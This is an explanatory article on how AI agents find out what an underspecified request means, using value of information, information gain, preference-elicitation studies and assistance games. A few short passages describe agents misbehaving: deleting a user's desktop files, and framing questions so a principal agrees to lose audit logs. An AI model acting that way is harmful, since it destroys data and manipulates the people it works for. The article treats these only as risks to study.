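# How AI agents find out what a person wants before they act

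## Why an agent must find out what its principal wants

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out tasks on a person's behalf, such as editing files, sending messages, running other programs or buying things. Few people tell an agent everything they want, so it has to find out the rest. It can ask, watch, look through records, or do something and see whether the person objects. The question of how to choose among these methods predates today's agents, and statisticians, economists and roboticists have all worked on versions of it.

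Suppose the person who looks after a company's web server is running out of disk space and tells an agent to "delete the old logs". Logs are files in which software records events, such as page visits and errors, and when they happened. Some are audit logs, which record who signed in and who changed which account, and companies keep those because an investigator or a regulator may want them years later. On this server both kinds are in one folder, and the person has not said whether to delete the audit logs too. If the agent wrongly keeps them, the disk stays too full and the person has to ask again, but if it wrongly deletes them, nobody can get them back.

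An agent's *principal*, a term from law and economics, is the person on whose behalf it acts. Other people may have a stake in the work without being principals. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's AI model Claude should behave, refers to the people Claude works "with or on behalf of". Only those it works on behalf of are principals. When an agent haggles with a supplier for a buyer, for example, its principal is the buyer.

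*Intent* means what the principal wants from the task, including what the request leaves unsaid. Here it covers both the free disk space and what happens to the audit logs. If the principal has never thought about the logs, that part of the intent does not exist yet when the agent starts work.

An *underspecified request* is one that fits several intents calling for different actions. If the same files should be deleted either way, the agent need not know whether the principal is clearing the disk to save money or to stop a crash. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) adds that underspecification depends on context as well as wording. "Delete the old logs" is underspecified unless a standing instruction already puts audit logs off limits. The paper also distinguishes underspecification from error. An agent that is told to request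 $30 from Daniel but pays him $30 instead has made an error, because it had all the information it needed. An agent that is told to "handle" some payment requests and pays the overdue tickets among them has chosen one of several possible readings.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) claims that real-world requests are often underspecified. Developers list destructive misreadings of such requests among their known risks. OpenAI (2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes every file on a user's desktop when asked to "clean up my desktop". OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety document for a coding model, warns that "clean the folder" can hide commands that destroy data.

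*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts agents' responses to such a request by whether the agent asks, states an assumption and proceeds, or proceeds with no sign of having noticed anything. When an agent guesses without noticing and happens to be right, the principal cannot tell the guess from good judgement.

### Missing, ambiguous and contradictory details

*HIL-BENCH* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents know when to ask for help. It defines a *blocker* as a detail an agent needs to do a task correctly, and sorts blockers by what is wrong with the detail.

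A request may leave out information the agent needs. For example, someone might ask a friend to book a table for Friday without saying for how many people. One *HIL-BENCH* task is to count the "quick pit stops" in a motor-racing database, with no definition of "quick".

It may be ambiguous: the words are there, and they fit more than one thing. "Invite Anna" is ambiguous to anyone with two Annas in their address book, and "countries in the Middle East" yields different lists depending on who is asking. (She and colleagues keep the word "ambiguity" for a property of language; here it means any detail with several valid readings.)

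A request may also be contradictory, as when someone asks for a train ticket for Saturday the 14th and the 14th is a Sunday. The traveller has to say whether to keep the day or the date.

The logs request can contain all of these. It gives no cut-off age, the word "logs" may or may not include audit logs, and a policy file on the same server might require staff to keep every log for a year. The categories overlap, since "old" without a cut-off could count as missing or as ambiguous. More importantly in practice, an agent discovers many blockers only after it has started work. A request for schools' "overall" rating looks complete until the agent opens the database and finds seven rating columns with similar labels.

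### Ways of finding out

By asking, an agent can learn things that no record contains, and one good exchange may be enough. Tzolov (2026), in *Spring AI Agentic Patterns (Part 2)*, shows a travel assistant that asks about interests, season and budget before it suggests Portugal, Greece or Slovenia as the next EU country to visit. A traveller can answer those questions offhand, but others are harder, and *Asking What Matters* treats whether the user can answer as one mark of a useful question. Asking also covers only what the agent thinks to ask about, so an agent that has not noticed the audit logs will not ask about them.

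An agent can watch what its principal does without requiring any effort from the principal, but behaviour doesn't reveal the reason for a choice. If the principal copies the audit logs to a backup disk every month, that suggests the logs matter. The principal may be protecting files that must never be lost, or may be making copies so that the originals can be deleted. Behaviour can still be strong evidence when it bears directly on the current task. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits to the same files, and rewarded the model when it left those edits alone.

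Files and records often already contain the answer. In *Seeing like an agent* (2026), Anthropic describes how its coding agent, Claude Code, at first received extracts chosen by other software and later got a search tool to find context itself. On the server, a search might turn up a retention policy, a message from the legal department or a script from last year's clean-up. But such documents go out of date, and a policy records what the company requires, which may differ from what the principal wants now. Some facts were never written down. Elfeki and colleagues build their tasks around such facts, which an agent can get only by asking.

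When an agent shows a plan or a draft, the principal only has to recognise mistakes, which people are often better at than listing their wishes in advance. But a plan can leave out an important detail. A principal who has forgotten that the audit logs are in the log folder will approve "Delete all files in the log folder older than 90 days" because it looks harmless.

The remaining way to find out is to act and take correction. A finished result can reveal wants that the principal could not have put into words beforehand. The principal can also correct the agent partway through, and OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* describes how users can send new instructions while the model is still working. Correction works only if the principal notices the mistake and someone can undo it. If the agent deletes audit logs, nobody may notice until an auditor asks for them, and the logs may be unrecoverable.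 The agent can reduce this risk by moving the logs to a holding folder for a month before erasing them, but this does little to free space on a full disk unless the folder is on another disk.

### Belief and Bayes' rule

None of these sources is conclusive, so an agent needs some way of adding them up. The standard tool is a *belief*, meaning the probabilities that the agent assigns to the possible intents. Bayes' rule tells it how to change them when evidence arrives. For an intent $I$ and a piece of evidence $E$,

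$$P(I \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid I)\,P(I)}{\sum_{J} P(E \mid J)\,P(J)}$$

The agent multiplies the old probability of each intent by how likely the evidence would be if the person had that intent, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose the agent considers two intents, "keep the audit logs" at 60% and "delete everything" at 40%. It searches the folder and finds a note from the principal that the auditors need the logs until March. The agent estimates a 60% chance of finding such a note if the principal wants the logs kept, and a 10% chance if the principal wants everything deleted, because the note might be left over from an earlier year. Multiplying each intent's initial probability by the chance of finding the note gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for "keep" and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 for "delete". Dividing 0.36 by the total of 0.40 gives "keep" a new probability of 90%.

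Now the agent asks whether the audit logs should go too, and the principal answers no. If the probability of that answer is 98% under "keep" and 2% under "delete everything" (people sometimes misread questions), the agent's belief in "keep" rises from 90% to about 99.8%. The agent learns about the principal's intent from a question only if different intents would produce different answers. If it had asked "Shall I delete the old logs now?", its belief would have stayed at 90%, because the principal would have said yes under either intent.

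Whether 90% is good enough to act on depends on the stakes and the value of information. The value of information is how much the agent can expect an answer to improve its choice, leaving aside the drawbacks of asking.

The arithmetic is correct, but it rests on assumptions. The agent has assumed both the list of possible intents and the figures of six in ten and one in ten for how this principal behaves. The principal may want something that isn't on the list, such as moving the audit logs to cheaper storage. The agent has then given that intent a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it. Most current agents don't keep an explicit table like this. Any beliefs they have are implicit in the model, and one has to infer them from what the agents write and do.

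### How language-model agents ask

A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to produce more text in response to its input. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as functions that read files or send emails. The model receives the request and a description of the tools, then writes a call to one of them. Ordinary software executes the call and returns the output, and the model chooses its next step. At each step, according to She and colleagues, the model can call another tool, ask the user for clarification or finish.

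In many products, the agent asks questions by calling a tool. Anthropic's developer documentation describes one named AskUserQuestion. Each call contains one to four questions with two to four options each, and work stops until the user answers, however long that takes. Helper agents that the main agent starts cannot use the tool, so a helper assigned to clear the log folder could not ask directly about the audit logs. Anthropic settled on a separate tool after two other designs worked less well. The first attached questions to the agent's plan, which left it unclear what should happen if an answer contradicted the plan. The second had the model write its questions in a fixed text format, but the model sometimes dropped options or abandoned the format.

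The other common arrangement is a planning stage before any change. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) describes how Google's coding agent can read files and search, but not edit the project, while it prepares a plan. The agent can pause to question the user, then submits the plan for review. This might be enough for the logs, since reading the folder would reveal the audit files. Planning helps less when a blocker appears halfway through the changes.

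When a task runs for hours, pausing to ask a question can hold up the work. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (2026) reports on test versions of OpenAI's coding agent in which a question stays in a corner of the screen while the agent keeps working. The user can answer later or skip the question, in which case the agent gets no reply. Such an agent could clear the ordinary logs while waiting for an answer about the audit logs.

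### Four views

People who study or build agents disagree about how much of this asking there should be, and their positions fall into four broad views.

On one view, an agent should estimate how much an answer would improve its choice and weigh that against the time, effort and interruption the question would impose on the principal. It should ask when the improvement is larger, and otherwise act without asking.

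An agent should plan as though its estimate of the principal's goal could be wrong, and keep revising that estimate from what the principal says and does for as long as it works. The assistance game is a formal model of this approach, in which the person and the agent share a goal that only the person knows at the start.

An agent should act on a good guess and ask questions only before destructive or irreversible steps. A capable agent can fill most gaps from context, and a principal often finds it easier to correct a concrete result than to answer questions about an imaginary one.

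**An agent should be wary of taking a principal's answers at face value.** People often form a preference while answering, so the wording of the question and the options it offers help shape that preference. The agent may then mistake the effect of its own questions for what the principal already wanted.

Products mix these views. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra model asks questions when the answer could change the outcome, which is close to the first view. In the same guide, it gives developers a prompt to "bias towards action", which belongs to the third.

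Much of the disagreement is about four questions. The first is whether agents notice what they do not know. An agent that is certain of the wrong reading expects no benefit from asking, whatever rule it follows. The second is whether developers can teach agents to ask well. If they cannot, the case for asking rarely gets stronger, at least where mistakes are easy to undo. The third is how much questions help, and how much of a burden they are, when the agent asks real people, who get tired, misread things and are not always available. The fourth is when questioning becomes manipulation, which is hidden influence on a person's answers or preferences that the person would reject if they understood it. For example, an agent whose developers reward it for freeing disk space could ask whether the principal wants "a full clean-up" or "a partial one" without mentioning that the full one would delete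 the audit logs.

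## The case for asking when the answer is worth its cost

People who hold this view treat asking a question as an action with benefits and drawbacks, like any other the agent can take. An answer has no value if it wouldn't change what the agent does, however much the agent would learn from it.

### Value of information

The idea comes from decision analysis, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard worked out how much someone should be willing to pay for a fact before making a decision.

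For an agent, the value of information of a question is the expected value of the best action after the answer, minus the expected value of the best action now. Write $U(a, I)$ for how good action $a$ is when the principal's intent is $I$, and $y$ for the possible answers to a question $q$. Then

$$V(q) = \sum_{y} P(y \mid q)\,\max_{a} \sum_{I} P(I \mid y, q)\,U(a, I) \;-\; \max_{a} \sum_{I} P(I)\,U(a, I)$$

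For each possible answer, the agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule, finds the action it would then take and works out how well that action would do on average. It averages these results, giving more weight to likelier answers, and subtracts what it would expect to get by acting without asking. This difference cannot be negative, because the agent can ignore the answer. The agent then subtracts the cost of asking.

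Take the logs request again, with new numbers. The agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the principal wants every old log deleted and a 20% chance that the principal wants the audit logs spared. It scores the outcomes like this, in arbitrary units:

| Action | Principal wants all old logs deleted (80%) | Principal wants the audit logs spared (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all old logs | +10 | −60 | −4 |
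| Spare the audit logs | +6 | +10 | +6.8 |

If the agent doesn't ask, it should spare the audit logs, which scores 6.8 on average. If it asks and always gets a correct answer, it scores 10 whichever intent the principal has, so asking raises its average score by 3.2. The agent should ask if it deducts 2 for interrupting the principal, but not if it deducts 4.

People misread questions, though. If one answer in ten is wrong, 74 out of 100 principals would answer "delete everything", and two of those 74 would really want the audit logs spared. Deleting everything still scores better on average after that answer, despite the occasional loss of 60. But wrong answers lower the agent's average score after asking from 10 to 8.28, so the question is worth only 1.48. If more than about 19% of answers were wrong, the question would be worth nothing, because the agent would do best to spare the audit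 logs whatever the principal said.

The value of the question also depends on what else the agent could do. Suppose the server writes both kinds of log into the same files, so the agent can only delete everything or do nothing, and doing nothing scores 0. Without asking, it should do nothing. A correct answer would let it delete the files in the 80% of cases where that is right, scoring 10 each time, so the question is worth 8. That is two and a half times as much as before, even though the agent is just as unsure of the principal's intent.

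### Planning several questions

An agent may need more than one answer. *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, 2000) proposes a procedure in which the agent repeatedly asks the question with the highest value of information and then works out its best plan again. It stops once the expected loss from acting on that plan falls below a set threshold.

However, an agent can make a mistake by looking only one question ahead. Suppose that one in four of the principal's answers is wrong. A single answer is then useless for the logs, since the error rate is above 19%. But two answers with independent errors are worth 0.925 together, because if both are "delete everything", the agent can be confident enough to do it. An agent that values each question by itself would never ask the first one, so it would never get both answers.

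*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) treats the whole exchange as a planning problem. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a standard model for planning a series of actions when the true state is hidden. Here the hidden state is what the person wants, and each answer gives partial evidence about it. The agent weighs the person's time and effort against the quality of the final decision, so it can skip questions about preferences that have little effect on that decision. Boutilier explains that this is hard in practice because both the possible preferences and the possible questions vary continuously, which standard methods for solving POMDPs can't handle. Most of the later systems described below choose one question at a time.

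### Information gain

Many of these systems also replace value of information with a measure that is easier to compute. *Information gain* is how much an answer is expected to reduce the agent's uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy,

$$H(I) = -\sum_{I} P(I)\,\log_2 P(I)$$

which is one bit for a fair coin and zero for a certainty. The information gain of a question is the entropy now minus the expected entropy after the answer:

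$$G(q) = H(I) - \sum_{y} P(y \mid q)\,H(I \mid y, q)$$

In the logs example, the agent starts with 0.72 bits of uncertainty. A perfect answer removes all of it, and an answer that is wrong one time in ten removes about half. The formula doesn't include payoffs, so the agent can use it without good figures for them. Developers can also use information gain as a reward when they train an agent to ask. But because the formula leaves out payoffs, the agent may be measuring the wrong thing. The next table keeps the payoffs from the first logs example and changes only the agent's belief.

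| Belief that the principal wants everything deleted | Information gain of a perfect answer | Best action without asking | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bit | Spare the audit logs | 2.0 |
| 80% | 0.72 bits | Spare the audit logs | 3.2 |
| 95% | 0.29 bits | Delete everything | 3.5 |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | Delete everything | 0.7 |

At 95% confidence, the agent is now sure enough to delete everything if it can't ask, with a one-in-twenty chance of a very bad outcome for the principal. Asking protects against that risk, so the question is worth more than it was at 50%, even though it yields less than a third as much information.

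An agent that picks the question with the highest information gain can pick a useless one. If it thinks the principal is equally likely to be saving money or stopping a crash, asking about the motive would give it one bit of information, while asking about the audit logs would give it 0.72 bits. But the agent would delete the same files whichever motive the principal gave.

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example. A robot has four moves in which to collect food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know, and it can ask the person to rate a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. Only two routes could be the best. Both pass the cherry and miss the pear, so the robot needs ratings only for the apple and the corn. If it tries to reduce its uncertainty about every item, it asks four questions when two would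 be enough.

Their remedy still uses information gain, but applies it to the difference in value between two plausible plans. The agent finds the pair whose difference it is most unsure of, then asks the question that would most reduce that uncertainty. In simulated driving and movement tasks, this method did as well as earlier ones or better, with significantly fewer questions.

Information gain does have a mathematical advantage, which Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) use in their robotics paper, *Asking Easy Questions*. Extra questions add less and less information, measured in bits, so an agent that picks the best single question each time cannot fall far behind the best possible series of questions. Value of information offers no such guarantee, because a later answer can be worth more than an earlier one. When a quarter of the answers were wrong, the first answer about the logs was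 worth nothing and the second was worth 0.925.

### Comparison questions

People often find it easier to choose between two options than to describe what they want, so many systems learn preferences by showing pairs. To learn from a choice, the agent needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If $u_A$ and $u_B$ stand for how much the person likes options A and B, then

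$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

When a person likes options A and B equally, the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. If the person's liking for A is higher by 1, the model gives A a 73% chance, and if it is higher by 3, 95%. Most systems describe each option by a set of features and treat a person's liking for it as a weighted sum of them. A reader who gives science a weight of 2 and celebrity news a weight of 0.5 would choose a science article over a celebrity one about 82% of the time. The agent learns the weights by using Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about them after each choice.

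Under the model, a comparison between two nearly equal options is a bad question because the answer is close to a coin toss. But Bıyık and colleagues found that a popular method of the time tended to produce such questions. In their example, a household robot needs to know how fast to reach for a plate, and any preferred speed up to 10 metres per second seems equally likely. The method picks questions that rule out as many possibilities as they can, so the robot asks whether the person would prefer 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, which nobody can tell apart. The researchers also proved that, by the method's own measure, no question scores higher than one that offers the same movement twice.

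Information gain avoids this. One can rewrite it as the agent's uncertainty about what the person will answer, minus the person's own uncertainty when answering:

$$G(q) = H(y \mid q) - \sum_{I} P(I)\,H(y \mid I, q)$$

A question scores well if the agent can't predict the answer but the person finds it obvious. With the logs, and if the person answers wrongly 10% of the time, the agent's uncertainty about the answer is 0.83 bits. The person's errors account for 0.47 bits of that, which leaves 0.36 bits of information about what the person wants.

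Bıyık and colleagues tested this with 15 people on simulated driving and object-tossing tasks, and with 12 people on a real robot. Each participant answered 30 questions per task, half from each method, without knowing which was which. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour that resulted from those questions. The groups were small, but the differences were statistically significant. They suggest that an agent can ask easier questions without learning more slowly.

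### Language models take over the asking

All of these methods require someone to decide in advance which features matter. This is manageable for a robot arm but much harder for a request like "find me something to read". From 2023, researchers gave parts of the job to language models.

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li, Tamkin and colleagues left nearly all of this work to GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Their method, GATE, uses no list of intents or formula. One prompt tells the model to use the conversation so far to ask something informative and easy to answer. Another tells it to predict the person's choices from the finished conversation. The researchers tried three kinds of question: invented examples for the person to judge, yes-or-no questions and open-ended questions.

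Researchers recruited 388 people and chose three subjects on which people differ: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept as valid. Some participants had five minutes to answer the model's questions, others had five minutes to label ready-made examples, and the rest wrote a short paragraph about what they wanted. Each participant and the model then separately judged a set of new cases.

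In six out of ten settings, the model predicted people better after asking them questions than after reading descriptions they had written. On a measure that also rewarded learning quickly, asking questions did better in seven. Yes-or-no questions beat the written descriptions on every subject, although the groups for the loaf of bread were too small to rule out chance. People found answering questions no more demanding than writing, and often less. The researchers saw no sign that the questions had changed anyone's judgements.

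Part of the explanation may be that people are bad at describing their own wishes. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, and later accepted one that ended in .edu.

GATE showed that a language model could hold this kind of conversation, but the model chose its questions without calculating how informative each would be. In *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023) added that calculation. Their agent had GPT-4 propose eight questions at a time, estimated the information gain of each and asked the one with the highest estimate. In 150 shopping tasks, the agent had to work out which of ten similar products a simulated user had in mind, using only yes-or-no questions. Ten equally likely products represent 3.3 bits of uncertainty, and a yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit, so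 even perfect questioning takes three or four questions. With the calculation, the agent did better after three questions than GPT-4 alone did after four.

Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, divided the work differently, between GPT-4 and a Bayesian model, in a system called OPEN. GPT-4 lists ten features of news articles, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance. The Bayesian model maintains a probability distribution over the weight a particular reader gives each feature. The system then considers 990 distinct comparisons between pairs of features and selects the one with the highest expected information gain. GPT-4 turns that comparison into an ordinary question with two sample articles, and the system uses the reader's choice to update the distribution through the Bradley–Terry model.

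About 40 people tried each version of the system. They answered questions for five minutes and then picked one New York Times article from each of 15 pairs. OPEN predicted these choices better than any version in which GPT-4 chose the questions, made the predictions or did both. When the researchers removed the wording step and showed people the raw feature lists, the predictions became significantly worse. People's own rankings of the ten features also predicted their choices poorly, which fits the .edu example.

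Given the same questions and answers, the Bayesian model predicted people better than GPT-4 did, so part of OPEN's advantage came from making better use of the answers. When GPT-4 made the predictions, its own open-ended questions worked far better than any comparisons, including the ones OPEN had selected. The Bayesian model can't read free-form answers, so nobody could test the open-ended questions with the better predictor.

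*APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) uses both information gain and something close to value of information in a home robot that puts groceries in a fridge. The robot sees two examples of how the person does it, and a language model writes several rules that would explain them, such as which shelf is for fruit. The robot makes a plan for each rule and scores every plan under every rule. It stops asking when some plan has a small expected loss compared with the best plan for whichever rule is true. This expected loss equals the value of a perfect answer. In the logs example, sparing the audit logs loses 4 points in 80% of cases and nothing in the rest, which again averages 3.2 points.

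If the expected loss is still too high, the language model drafts yes-or-no questions that would distinguish between possible rules, and the robot asks the one with the highest information gain, meaning the one expected to reduce its uncertainty most. In 100 test cases with a simulated user, the robot found a correct rule 58% of the time, after an average of 2.15 questions. A language model that handled the whole exchange by itself did so 39% of the time and asked more than three times as many questions.

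### Starting from a better belief

More recent work tries to improve an agent's beliefs about a person before it asks anything. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) deals with new users about whom the agent knows nothing. The system learns which preferences go together from other people's complete preference profiles. For example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. A single answer can then change the agent's beliefs about many preferences it has not asked about.

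The researchers tested this on medical, mathematical, common-sense and social questions, where the agent had to find out what kind of explanation each user wanted. The agent could ask about 15 possible preferences, of which a typical user cared about two to four. After five questions, the system achieved 80.8% of the improvement that complete knowledge of the user would have brought. A language model trained by trial and error to question users achieved 68.5%.

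However, an agent that asked nothing and gave everyone what the average user wants achieved about 75%, so the five questions added only about five percentage points. Choosing them by calculation mattered even less, since five calculated questions did as well as six random ones. A good first guess clearly leaves less to gain by asking, and whether the gain is worth five interruptions depends on the user and the task. The users were also simulated and gave short, consistent answers. Real people may be harder to interpret.

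Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, start from what the principal has already shown the agent. Someone who demonstrates how to carry a cup of coffee may keep it well away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from people. A robot that learns from this will draw false conclusions about people and waste its first questions on correcting them. In their method, the robot estimates which features the demonstrations covered well, which ones the person neglected and which are irrelevant to the task. It keeps what it learned about the well-covered features, starts over on the neglected ones and assumes that the irrelevant ones don't matter. When the robot then chooses questions by information gain, it asks about the neglected features without further adjustment.

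The robot also explains what it is unsure about, and asks the person to focus on that when comparing two movements. In simulation, the corrected belief alone improved the robot's behaviour by 13% on average after five questions, compared with the standard method. The largest improvement, 30.8%, came after four questions in a task where the demonstrations had neglected two features. In a study with 12 people, the corrected belief and the explanations each helped significantly, and their combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the participants' workload.

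This is good evidence, with some reservations, that an agent can get more out of each question by telling the person what the question is for. In the human study, the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so that study did not test whether the robot could find them itself. When a person looks at only one feature, their answers also don't show how to balance it against the others. In the simulations with one neglected feature, the robots that gave explanations improved quickly at first, then got worse with more questions. Some participants also noticed the difficulty of balancing features. One was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to do the balancing personally.

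### What the calculation needs

To work out whether a question is worth asking, an agent needs a list of possible intents, a number for how good or bad each outcome would be, and a value for the principal's time. In practice, it may have none of these.

The list of possible answers is a problem because the agent can only value answers it can foresee. Wang and colleagues assume that one of the robot's rules is right, and Handa and colleagues work with ten fixed features. Language models help because they can write a list for almost any request and interpret a reply that isn't on it. But the formula still undervalues an open question whose main benefit is to reveal something nobody had thought of.

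The agent could reserve some probability for intents it hasn't listed. Suppose it gives them a 5% chance and assumes that, in those cases, sparing the audit logs would score −40 and the right action would score +10. An open question that reliably uncovered such intents would be worth 5% of that 50-point difference, or 2.5, for that reason alone. But the agent has no basis for any of these numbers.

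The payoffs raise a similar difficulty, because they depend on the preferences the agent is trying to learn. Boutilier and Chajewska therefore have the agent ask about the payoffs themselves. An agent can also manage with rough figures more often than one might expect. In the logs example with perfect answers, the question is worth 3.2 whether wrongly deleting the audit logs loses 60 points or 6,000, because in both cases the agent would keep them if it couldn't ask. The question's value depends instead on the smaller loss from being too cautious, which is the difference between +10 and +6. If caution lost only 1 point instead of 4, the question would be worth 0.8.

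When answers are unreliable, higher stakes can make a question worthless. If one answer in ten is wrong and the loss from a mistaken deletion exceeds 134, the agent should spare the audit logs even after the principal tells it to delete everything. To delete them, it would need a more reliable answer, which it might get by showing the principal the files. On this view, whether an agent should ask when the stakes are high depends on whether there is a safe alternative, how much that alternative gives up, and how far the agent can trust the answer.

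The value of the person's time is the hardest of the three to estimate. Li and colleagues define an objective that weights the person's effort and the accuracy of the result. But their experiments compared methods at a fixed level of effort, so they never had to choose the weights.

Bıyık and colleagues give the most developed reply. They subtract a cost from each question's information gain. The cost can reflect how long the question takes to answer, how many similar questions the person has already seen or how hard it is to understand. They prove that the robot should stop asking once no remaining question's gain exceeds its cost. Easy questions also make the cost matter less, since they take less effort and produce fewer wrong answers. Merker and colleagues similarly measured a lower workload when the robot explained its questions.

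This reply works better for choosing among questions than for deciding whether to ask at all. Subtracting a question's cost from its information gain requires expressing that cost in bits, and a bit has no fixed value. In the logs example, a bit was worth about 4 points when the agent could spare the audit logs and 11 when it could not. To test the stopping rule, Bıyık and colleagues used simulated users to find the cost at which questioning ended about when learning levelled off. The test shows that the rule works once someone has set the cost, but leaves open what cost real people would assign. They also acknowledge that their estimate of which questions are easy is only as good as their model of how people choose. The cost also varies for the same person, since a question about audit logs is a small burden in the middle of a conversation with the agent and a much larger one at three in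 the morning.

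## The case for planning under lasting uncertainty about the goal

Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Rohin Shah, Anca Dragan and their colleagues, many of them at the University of California, Berkeley, argue that an agent should treat its principal's behavior as evidence about a goal it never fully knows. This evidence includes the principal's answers to questions, the changes they undo, the files they open or ignore, and their decisions to stop the agent partway through a task. In this approach, the agent's only goal is to achieve the principal's goal, which it isn't told. This gives the agent a reason to ask questions without a separate rule for when to ask.

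### The assistance game

The standard model comes from a 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues. It builds on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and works out which goal would explain the behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes two problems with using this method to build a helper. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should want the person to have coffee, rather than want coffee itself. Second, someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because they never show where the spare coffee is or what happens if the pot stays on the hotplate. A person who knew the robot was learning would explain these things, and the robot would ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

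They therefore described helping as a game with two players, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. It consists of

- a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, the ways the world can be;
- a set of actions for the person, $\mathcal{A}^H$, and another for the agent, $\mathcal{A}^R$;
- a rule $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ that gives the probability of each next state;
- a set $\Theta$ of possible goals, one of which, $\theta$, is the true one;
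- a reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ for each step, which both players receive;
- starting probabilities $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The person sees $\theta$ at the start and the agent does not. At each step, both see the state, choose an action and observe what the other did. Both try to maximise the same quantity,

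$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

On the company server, the state is the contents of the disk, $\theta$ includes what the principal wants done with the audit logs, and messages between the agent and the principal count as actions. The agent gets no reward for obeying or winning approval. It is rewarded only if the result suits $\theta$, so it benefits from learning what the principal wants, and the principal benefits from teaching it.

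A small example in the paper shows how a person can benefit from teaching a robot what they want. The two make paperclips, each worth $\theta$ to the person, and staples, each worth $1-\theta$. The person goes first and makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples. Someone working alone would make two staples. If the person did this, and the robot assumed they had chosen as if working alone and had thought every value of $\theta$ equally likely, it would conclude that $\theta$ is below a half, estimate it at 0.25 on average, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 on their own items but show the robot that they like both about equally. The robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50.

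Games in which several players have private information are usually extremely hard to solve. Here the only private information is $\theta$, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this reduces the game to a much simpler problem, a partially observable Markov decision process, which is the model Boutilier used for series of questions. A single imaginary coordinator, who can't see $\theta$, plans for both players by deciding what the person should do under each possible goal and how the agent should respond. The number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of goals. As a result, the agent can play perfectly while tracking only the current state and its belief about $\theta$.

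The problem becomes even simpler if the person's way of behaving is fixed, because the agent can then treat the person as part of its surroundings. An older model, the hidden-goal Markov decision process, does this. It can describe an agent that works out what someone is trying to do and helps, but it leaves out the person's reasons for teaching the agent. Even this simplified problem is hard to solve when there are many goals, which for years limited assistance games to small problems.

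### Asking, watching and hedging

In this kind of planning problem, an action can be valuable for what it changes, what it reveals, or both. The agent adds these two values together, so it doesn't need separate rules for asking questions and observing.

In the log example, with the same scores as before, assume an 80% chance that the principal wants everything deleted. Keeping the audit logs permanently has an expected score of 6.8. Asking scores 10 if the answer is always correct, before subtracting the penalty for asking. The agent can also delete the ordinary logs, which is right under either intent, and keep the audit logs for now while it watches whether the principal backs them up. If the agent infers the wrong intent from what it sees one time in ten, the expected score is 8.28, the same as for a question with that error rate, minus any penalty for the delay.

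If a question costs 4 and the delay costs 0.5, asking scores 6 and watching 7.78, so the agent should watch. If the principal is already chatting with the agent and a question costs only 1, asking scores 9 and wins. If the disk is nearly full, so that the delay costs 3, and the principal is asleep, the agent should spare the audit logs and finish. All three decisions come from the same calculation. (It can also produce behaviour that few people would want, since an agent can sometimes learn more about someone by withholding information and seeing what they choose.)

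### Learning the goal first and acting afterwards

Most of the questioning systems described so far first learn what the person wants, then predict or act. Shah and colleagues (2020) argued that this separation puts the agent at a disadvantage. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski (2022) draw on that argument, reasoning that when learning comes first, the agent's later decisions do not guide what it learns. An agent that learns while it acts can focus on reducing the uncertainty that affects its decisions.

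On the server, a two-phase agent would have to find out what the principal wants done with the audit logs before it touched anything. An agent that learns and acts at the same time could start by clearing the ordinary logs and checking the disk. If that freed enough space, it might never need to ask about the audit logs. If it found an unfamiliar type of log halfway through, it could ask then and show an example. If the principal restored a file the next day, it would learn from that too, whereas an agent that had stopped learning would carry on as before.

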